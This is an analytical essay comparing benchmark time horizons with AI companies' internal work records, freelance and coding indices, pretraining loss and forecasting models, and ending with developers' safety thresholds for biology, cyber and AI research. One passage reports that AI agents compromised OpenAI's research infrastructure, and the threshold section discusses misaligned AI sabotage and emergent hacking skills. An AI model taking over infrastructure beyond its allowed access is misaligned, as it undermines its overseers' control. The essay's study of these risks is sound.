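Google published comparable data in the model card (a document describing a model and its test results) for Gemini 4 Argon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares both companies' records with time horizons inferred from benchmarks, by converting models' ECI scores to METR time horizons. It also includes the horizons in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. The table shows how many times longer each estimate is than the horizon in the company's own records, at 80% success.

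| Source of the longer horizon | Compared with OpenAI's record | Compared with Google's record |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of matching models | 33 times | 41 times |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI scores of the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |

Dividing the 26.7-hour horizon in the last row by the ratios gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes on Google's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports other evidence from Google DeepMind that is consistent with these short horizons: about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code.

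The twelve-minute figure is compatible with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. In METR's formula, the log-odds of success fall by β each time task length doubles. The formula can be fitted to OpenAI's published success rates by placing each band of task lengths at its geometric mean, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Rough fit to OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
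| β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. It is so short because success falls slowly as OpenAI's tasks get longer, which means tasks must be much shorter for success to rise from 50% to 80%.

This also makes the 80% horizon sensitive to small changes in the data. Both values lie far below two hours, outside the range of the data used here. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, more than twice as long. The 50% horizon would have risen only from 133 minutes to 144.

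Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations or *AI 2027* would predict. The rough fit also shows slow growth, only about 30% in seven months. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling about every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 to four months. Agents at OpenAI became able to do many more long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, so whether the gap is widening depends mostly on how much reliability a job requires.

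At 50% success, the ratio between METR's horizons and those in OpenAI's records would grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.9 a year. This ratio is similar to *K*, the amount by which targeting inflates METR's horizons. *K* would have to triple every year for targeting to explain all of the recent acceleration, so OpenAI's records suggest that targeting explains only part of it. The comparison is loose because OpenAI has a strong incentive to train its agents for the work its own researchers do.

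### Objections to the comparison

Naam answers several critics in an addendum, including the objection that the ECI may be the wrong index. Converting ECI scores to hours does add a lot of error, and even direct measurements are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

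A gap remains even without the index. METR found that the best recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, it is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes from OpenAI's records. If METR's curve has a slope of 0.7, the corresponding 80% horizon would be about ten hours, which suggests that the 26.7 hours behind Naam's largest ratios is too high.

Critics also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case records from OpenAI and Google would provide little evidence about the best models. This is a good objection to the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare one company's records with the best models from any company, but it doesn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare matching models. Whether Anthropic is far ahead can't be tested directly, because it hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

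The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, such as making an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. METR's suite contains few tasks like that, since people have completed most of them. If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, whatever their length, the agents' 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 34 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 78 minutes, and Naam's ratio of 33 would shrink to about 7.

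The two sets of hours may also be based on different kinds of workers. METR times skilled professionals who have never seen the project. In its original paper, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. If OpenAI's classifier bases its estimates on one of the company's own researchers, an hour in OpenAI's data could represent several hours in METR's. Together with a moderate share of impossible tasks, this could account for most of the 33-fold gap. Naam would still be right that a manager can't read METR's hours as hours of office work, but the gap would be much weaker evidence that benchmark gains are illusory.

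Naam's own explanation is that benchmark makers need tasks with clear success or failure, which leaves out the messiness of real work. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that at work it sometimes isn't clear what needs doing. METR's early data support Naam's explanation. Nathan Witkin pointed out in Transformer that, among tasks that took people at least a minute, no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now very old, and success on messy tasks has certainly risen since.

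### Faster research without longer tasks

Neither METR nor the *AI 2027* team seems to have replied directly to Naam. But METR had published very different evidence two weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, because Anthropic's unreleased models are stronger.

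*Grendel1209's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) argues that OpenAI's data should lower confidence in METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so its researchers should be getting a similar boost. Their use of agents and the amount of code they change have both risen sharply, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off.

That is a fair reason for doubt, but experiments also need computing power, which agents can't supply. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training containers, brought it back with heavy restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. A flat line that starts in July may partly reflect those restrictions.

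METR's result and Naam's can both be correct. A researcher who gives agents twenty short tasks a day and corrects their mistakes may work much faster, even if no agent can be trusted to work alone for an afternoon. METR also measured the speed-up with benchmarks of clearly defined tasks, so its estimate shows faster progress on that kind of task and, like the trend lines, doesn't measure progress on less clearly defined work. The Rundown AI adds that METR didn't run a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

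### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on paid work from outside AI companies. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design, game development, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer about 11.5 hours, and the average price was $632. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. People then compare the result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

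In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* listed 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

These scores fit OpenAI's internal records better than they fit METR's time horizons. Extending the October curve from OpenAI's data to tasks of 11.5 hours predicts a success rate of 25%, close to GPT-6 Astra's 21%. A model with a 50% horizon of one working week and METR's usual slope should succeed on about 78% of tasks that long. The close match with OpenAI's records is partly luck, since AI research and animation have little in common and the projects vary widely in length. Still, models performed well below the level METR's time horizons suggest on both sets of real tasks.

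However, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months spans trades that have little to do with mathematics competitions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is confined to a few technical fields. In the simple model of how much an index overstates progress, the rise implies that either transfer (τ) is substantial or developers have extended their training to a larger share of the world's work (*m*).

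The all-or-nothing scoring makes the rise look more sudden than it was. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client rejects it if any part is wrong. An agent that gets each part right 69% of the time will succeed on about 2.5% of projects. At 92%, it will succeed on about 43%. For the apparent doubling from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the success rate per part would only need to rise from about 86% to 92%.

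Many of the early failures were also basic. Mazeika and colleagues found that about 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted or unusable files, and about 36% were incomplete. An agent that has learned to open its own files and reread the brief would avoid many such failures in every trade. That would be real transfer, and training agents only on software could have produced it. These habits would not make the agent a better architect, so further gains on the index may depend more on skill in each trade.

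Even this index leaves out much of freelance work, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking with the client or working in a team. The agent starts with a complete brief, which is the hardest thing to get in many jobs.

### Code that a maintainer would merge

Code can pass a programming benchmark and still fall short of what the job requires. On SWE-bench Verified, a model's change to a project counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. The people who maintain a project ask for more, including readable code that fits the rest of the project. METR asked maintainers to review changes by AI agents that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. The blog post *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* cites this study as a reason for caution about METR's own time horizons, because real software work has no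 grader to check the answer.

Tests can also be too strict. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them (accept them into the project). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. A model that does very well on many programming tests therefore has about even odds of producing acceptable work on these tasks. One set of scores can't show whether code quality is improving as fast as correctness, so Cognition would need to run older models on the same tasks to find out.

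### Have freelance projects become training targets?

The Remote Labor Index is a good measure of general progress only as long as developers don't train specifically for the kind of work it tests. They are able to do so and have reason to. A finished freelance project contains most of what an RL environment needs: a brief, the input files and a professional's result to grade against. Projects cost $632 on average, about as much as an ordinary training task, so a developer could buy 10,000 of them for about $6 million.

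Nearly all of the index's projects are private, but developers can still train on similar ones, as they can with METR's secret tasks. Anthropic now lists the index when it launches a model, so a better score has some marketing value, but developers have a much stronger incentive to improve at this kind of work because customers pay for it.

If developers have done this, the agents' new skills are still real, but the rise is not evidence about trades whose work nobody has bought, or about jobs that don't produce a file.

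Breaking down the results by trade would help to distinguish broad transfer from targeted training. Broad transfer should raise success in most trades at about the same time, including those too small for any supplier of training data to target. Targeted training should produce large gains in some trades and little change in others, and the trades with large gains should differ between developers' models. Adding projects from a few obscure, undisclosed trades to the index each year would make this test stronger.

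## Trends and past predictions: what uneven progress does to forecasts

AI agents perform much worse on real work than METR's time horizons suggest. How much this should change a forecast depends on whether their performance on real work only lags behind their benchmark performance or is also improving more slowly. Enough time has passed to start checking several forecasts made since 2025.

### From a trend line to a date

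The simplest forecast starts from today's time horizon *H*<sub>0</sub>, chooses a target horizon *H*\*, and multiplies the number of doublings between them by the doubling time *d*:

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

If today's horizon is a 40-hour working week and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach the target of a 2,000-hour working year after 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months. The target is a matter of judgement, and making it ten times longer adds a year to the forecast.

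Some forecasters expect each doubling to come sooner than the last, because AI will speed up AI research. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same 5.6 doublings take about 16 months. An unlimited number of doublings would take 36 months, the sum of 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 and so on. The forecast date then depends much less on the target and mostly on whether the doublings keep getting shorter.

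The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses a more elaborate model. It extends METR's trend to the horizon at which the forecasters think AI could do all the coding at a leading developer. It then estimates how much faster research would go with that help, given that experiments would still need computing power. The forecasters separately estimate how good AI's research taste will be when it automates coding, and assume that taste then improves along with the model's general measure of AI progress. In the model, faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further.

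The step from measured coding to research is the doubtful one. The forecasters use horizons on automatically scored tasks to predict when AI will do a developer's real coding, and they tie their estimate of research taste to that date. If targeted training has raised the horizons more than it has raised either ability, the predicted date is too early. Forecasters can allow for this by choosing a longer target horizon, but nobody has measured how much longer it should be.

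Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, reduced the AI Futures model to eight parameters and forecast 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Having so few parameters makes it easier to see what drives that date. But someone still has to judge how much AI research today's systems can do, and benchmarks alone can't settle that.

### How a gap becomes a delay

Naam's comparison with OpenAI's records suggests that AI performance on real work is 33-fold behind performance on benchmarks. If so, and if both double every 3.6 months, performance on real work will reach a given level about five doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 33 ≈ 5), or 18 months, later than performance on benchmarks.

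A slower doubling time can cause larger forecast errors. The table uses illustrative numbers, not estimates, to show how long it would take for the horizon on real work to reach 167 hours, about one working month, when the benchmark horizon starts at one hour.

| Real work at the start | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the benchmark | 27 months | 53 months |
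| 33-fold behind | 45 months | 89 months |

Over this distance, halving the speed costs more than the 33-fold gap does: 26 months against 18, even if real work starts level.

A constant gap also matters less when progress is fast. With the older doubling time of seven months, a 33-fold gap would have meant a delay of almost three years. If impossible tasks account for much of Naam's gap and the true figure is nearer sevenfold, the delay at today's pace is ten months.

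By the same arithmetic, the 2.3-fold shift in horizons that ErnestScribbler calculated changes the forecast by about four months at the current pace, and a 10% error in the doubling time changes it by about three months over the distance in the table. Both are small compared with the 26-month difference if real work improves at half the speed.

OpenAI's records suggest that the true figure is between those in the two columns. In those records, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months in 2026. At that pace, it would take 37 months to go from one hour to 167 hours. The 80% horizon grew far more slowly, so the delay could be much longer for work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

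### Did scaling up reinforcement learning cause a temporary acceleration?

One argument from early 2026 was that tenfold yearly growth in time horizons would soon slow. It begins with the fact that reinforcement learning started with a tiny share of computing budgets, so developers could initially increase it very quickly without spending much more overall.

Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's computing power, and the developer increases that amount tenfold each year while its total computing power grows 3.5-fold, close to the historical rate. Reinforcement learning's share rises to about 3% after one year, 8% after two, 23% after three and 67% after four. Another tenfold increase would need almost twice the developer's total computing power, so from then on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total.

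A temporary acceleration still leaves a lasting gain. If time horizons double every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they end up about 11 times longer than they would have been, which equals two extra years of progress at the old pace. But because the acceleration is temporary, it would be a mistake to extend the faster trend for another two years and expect a second elevenfold gain.

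The prediction was that growth would slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doublings by about the end of the year. The ECI's growth did not slow in the early months. On Epoch AI's list of record scores, the best model went from 144.6 in March 2025 to 150 in August and 158.6 in March 2026, or about 15 points a year in both halves of the period.

Growth in time horizons doesn't appear to have slowed either. If time horizons had doubled every seven months after Claude Opus 4.5, the best model would have reached only about 13 hours by September 2026, well short of the working week that METR reported. But Opus 4.5's time horizon is uncertain, so the same pace could have led to anything from 5 to 55 hours, and this comparison alone can't rule out a slowdown.

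Toby Ord had a different reason to expect a slowdown. He argued that reinforcement learning scales poorly and that much of the recent improvement came from inference scaling, in which a model uses more computing power on each task, usually by writing a much longer chain of reasoning. This makes each use of the model more expensive, and Ord warned that some models' hourly costs were approaching those of human workers. If developers could extend time horizons only by spending more per task, the trend would stop once AI cost more than the people it replaced.

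Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this view. A reader of the post suggested a simple check of whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do. If a model finishes one-hour tasks for $10 each, and its successor a year later finishes ten-hour tasks for $60 each, the cost per task has risen sixfold but the cost per hour of human work has fallen from $10 to $6. A developer could sustain that for years, but not if the ten-hour tasks cost $300 each, which would raise the cost per hour to $30.

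Targeting may also have contributed to the acceleration. Epoch AI found a speed-up on every measure it examined except WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these. However, longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, so the timing can't show which caused the acceleration.

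### Pretraining loss, a measure that post-training can't change

Developers measure pretraining loss before any reinforcement learning begins, so targeted post-training cannot raise or lower it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The developer gives the model some text it hasn't seen and records the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is

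$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where *N* is the number of tokens. A model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% would have a loss of (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3 ≈ 0.77. Lower is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on text prediction in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argues that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so progress in prediction is the key thing to track. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40%, and 47% for the correct next token.

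In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. For a model starting from 0.76, the predicted date of reaching that range depends almost entirely on which slope the forecaster extends.

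| Slope | Fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 33 months | 44 months |
| Average since GPT-3.5 (rough calculation) | 0.047 | 15 months | 20 months |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | 6 months |

The middle row would be the sensible choice if OpenAI was only catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that catching up should be the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then also use computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. On this account, the slope is steep because OpenAI is working through a backlog, and it will flatten when the backlog is gone.

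The earlier part of the record fits this explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, although GPT-4.5 did better than either. The slow slope of 0.022 therefore averages a quick drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with a long period of almost no change. Almost any normal progress after such a period would look like a sharp acceleration.

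Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), gives some further support. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. METR now puts OpenAI's acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their figures can't be compared directly.

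Some of OpenAI's break could come from the measurement. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and the loss rises even though the model is no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart could understate progress during the standstill in the middle years.

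Targeting can also affect loss. The text used to measure it comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so putting more code into pretraining would improve the figure without necessarily helping with law or nursing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The models were small and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, but if the same is true at the frontier, developers can target pretraining too, by choosing what goes into it. Loss reported separately for text from many fields would be a much better guide to general progress.

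### Why the capability indices didn't jump

A severalfold speedup in pretraining would be expected to make benchmark scores rise faster too, but METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own composite index, the MCI, in early 2026. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested, as only a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss barely moves. Techkoll summarises their suggestion.

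OpenAI's earlier models show how large the effect can be. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of that 22-point difference. The difference is larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 that is used to set the ECI's scale.

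This suggests that the people who predicted a slowdown may have been right that reinforcement learning would run out of room, but wrong about the total because pretraining recovered at the same time. Suppose, using invented figures, that an index rises 15 points a year. In 2025 all 15 points come from post-training, and in 2026 eight come from pretraining and seven from post-training. The trend line stays straight even though the contribution from reinforcement learning has roughly halved. Nobody outside the companies can measure the two contributions, but this would explain why loss broke its trend and the indices did not.

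Because pretraining covers more subjects, gains may also transfer more widely, so fifteen points gained in 2026 might represent broader progress than fifteen points gained in 2025. If so, a forecaster who applies the same discount to both years would be too pessimistic about 2026. The evidence for this is thin because the published loss figures cover little besides code.

### Developers' internal indices

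Developers can also track unreleased models, so they may see an acceleration before outsiders do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on more than eleven weeks inside the company. It estimates that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

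The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

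Whether the faster pace will last depends on its cause. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a LessWrong writer, suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year after OpenAI's. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. Each company has had one such acceleration, and nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's, because the agents of that time were too weak.

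The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. If AI assistance caused the acceleration, better models should cause more of it. If the cause was the late arrival of reinforcement learning, the acceleration was a one-off, and Anthropic should face the same limits on its growth as everyone else.

More than one trend fits the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits quite well. A jump could come from building a larger model, a step that a developer can't repeat every few months.

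According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate rather than accelerating. It attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. Google's agents write most of its production code, so heavy use of AI evidently doesn't guarantee faster progress. The difference between the companies could be real. It could also come from their indices, since each company chose its own benchmarks and outsiders can't check how closely those match the tasks it trains for.

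### How past forecasts have done

Forecasters have recently been too cautious about measured progress. In spring 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly speed up progress. Outside estimates at the time put Mythos on the existing ECI trend. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team didn't expect a substantial acceleration either, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

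The size of Greenblatt's error depends on which of METR's figures one uses. If AI assistance caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, well above the range Greenblatt predicted. Under the same assumption, the 1.4-fold figure for all developers gives about 1.3 times, at the top of that range.

*AI 2027* looks early or late depending on what one measures. According to Mowshowitz, METR's estimate of the research speedup is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. But the scenario's time horizons, or how long AI can work reliably alone, were over 100 times longer than those in OpenAI's and Google's work records. *AI 2027* seems to have been roughly right about the speedup and much too optimistic about the horizons. A single verdict on this scenario, or on most forecasts about uneven systems, would hide such differences.

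### Correcting a forecast

A forecaster can build the unevenness into the calculation by adding two numbers. One is the gap *g*, the factor by which the field lags the benchmark today. The other is the relative speed *r*, the number of doublings in the field for each doubling on the benchmark, which does the same job as τ in the formula for overstated progress. The forecast becomes

$$T = \frac{d}{r}\left(\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0} + \log_2 g\right)$$

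With no gap (*g* = 1) and equal speed (*r* = 1), the ordinary extrapolation gives 27 months to go from one hour to 167 at the current pace. A sevenfold gap with equal speed gives 37 months, and a 33-fold gap with half the speed gives 89. A forecast of "three to seven and a half years" reflects what anyone knows about real work more fairly than one of 27 months, though it is much less impressive. If forecasters state *g* and *r*, readers can also see which number they disagree about and check each one separately later.

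The best way to estimate the two numbers is to test models on private tasks of kinds that developers are unlikely to have trained for. Researchers should test several generations of models, because a small error in each horizon can produce a large error in *r*. They would also need to replace any kind of task that developers begin to train for, even if the particular questions never leak.

Forecasting each field separately matters because *r* varies so much. Averaging computer use and self-driving, for example, would give a date that was wrong for both. For computer use, METR's comparison of domains supports a large *g* and an *r* near 1. For self-driving, where the doubling time is 20 months, the same 167-fold increase would take more than 12 years.

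For AI research itself, the right discount probably differs for each part of the job. Developers train models heavily to write and run experiments, and models have improved quickly at this, so a forecaster might set *r* close to 1 there. Forecasters have hardly any basis yet for estimating *r* for choosing which experiments to run. It would be better to forecast one date for automating the experiments and a much wider range for automating the choice of what to study.

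## Case records: thresholds for biology, cyber and AI research

A developer has to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards, and a domain threshold makes that a yes-or-no question. The developer can't answer with a range, the way a forecaster can for the date when AI will automate research. When a model's abilities are uneven, the answer can depend on which ones the developer tested.

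### The thresholds and what follows from reaching them

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind new weapons, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The third threshold covers settings where misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, could carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers automated research.

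Reaching a threshold used to have stricter consequences. Under an older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt on its own. At the lower biology threshold, it maintains its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests. For automated research, it plans to log all its critical AI development work, have AI search the logs for problems, and publish the findings with outside review.

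OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, rewritten in April 2025, has two capability levels in each field. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities, and that a High capability in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls.

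Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table summarises what each company looks for, using the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's High level.

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI (High) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significant help with known weapons for people with basic training; a higher threshold for new weapons | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Help for actors with low or medium resources that adds to expected severe harm |
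| Cyber | None | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of important flaws | Help with high-impact attacks that adds to expected severe harm |
| AI research | Replacing all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | As much help as a skilled mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | AI progress well above its historical rate, or full automation of any research team at similar cost |

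These thresholds all describe effects in the world, which no developer can measure directly before release, so developers rely instead on question sets, simulated tasks, trials with volunteers, expert opinion and surveys of their own staff. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI's framework doesn't describe its tests in detail either. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with an alert level set below the real threshold, so that it has time to prepare.

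### How uneven abilities mislead a threshold

Causing serious harm usually takes several skills, and each test measures only some of them. Training a model on questions like those in a test can raise its score and cause a false alarm, because the model may still lack the other skills.

Developers can miss dangerous abilities in other ways too. A dangerous ability may come from training aimed at something else, so a developer that tests only the fields it trains for won't see it. A threshold may require a complete set of skills when a few of them are enough to cause harm. Models that lack one necessary skill can look safe for several generations, then become dangerous in a single release when a developer adds that skill.

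### Biology: high scores, little measured help in the laboratory

Models passed experts on written tests some time ago. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, consists of questions about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

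Models can also help people with little training do much better at biology work done on a computer. In a trial by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published in 2026, novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't getting all of the models' knowledge. Anthropic found a smaller effect in 2025, when volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet.

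The effect mostly disappeared when novices had to do the work by hand. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work on a series of basic virology tasks with or without language models. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

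Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. Even ten successes against five wouldn't have been statistically significant, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling. In Active Site's pooled estimate, AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results rule out a fourfold improvement like the one seen in computer-based tasks, but not a smaller one that would still be worrying.

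Developers had already acted on their biology thresholds by then. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. For complete beginners, these alarms were probably false, or at least premature. The trial doesn't show that they were false for people with more training, who may need advice more than hands-on lab practice.

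The trial's models are also now far out of date, and later ones may be much better at noticing what has gone wrong in an experiment, so a small effect in 2025 doesn't justify removing the safeguards in 2026. The small effect is still a reason not to treat another ten points on a virology test as a measure of added danger, because a model that already outscores 94% of experts has little room to improve on such questions, while the physical work remains hard.

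Once the lower biology threshold has triggered ASL-3 protections early, it also can't distinguish a model that slightly improves a novice's odds of success from one that greatly improves them. The next threshold in Anthropic's policy is much higher and covers novel weapons. *AI and Biological Risk*, a set of forecasts about these thresholds, puts AI help for novices with existing weapons at late 2025, for experts with novel weapons at late 2026, and for novices with novel weapons at early 2028. If these forecasts are roughly right, the danger from existing weapons could grow for a year or more without reaching a new threshold.

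### Cyber: a danger that came from training in code

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's researchers wrote at the time that they had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that its hacking skills followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

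Anthropic's account is plausible, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one, and controlled experiments have found transfer between closely related technical subjects. If Anthropic once held back on training for cybersecurity contests, as shash42 suspected, better coding ability eventually supplied much of the skill anyway. But a developer looks less responsible for a danger it didn't aim for, and only Anthropic knows what was in the training data. "Not explicitly" also leaves room for some security exercises among the programming tasks.

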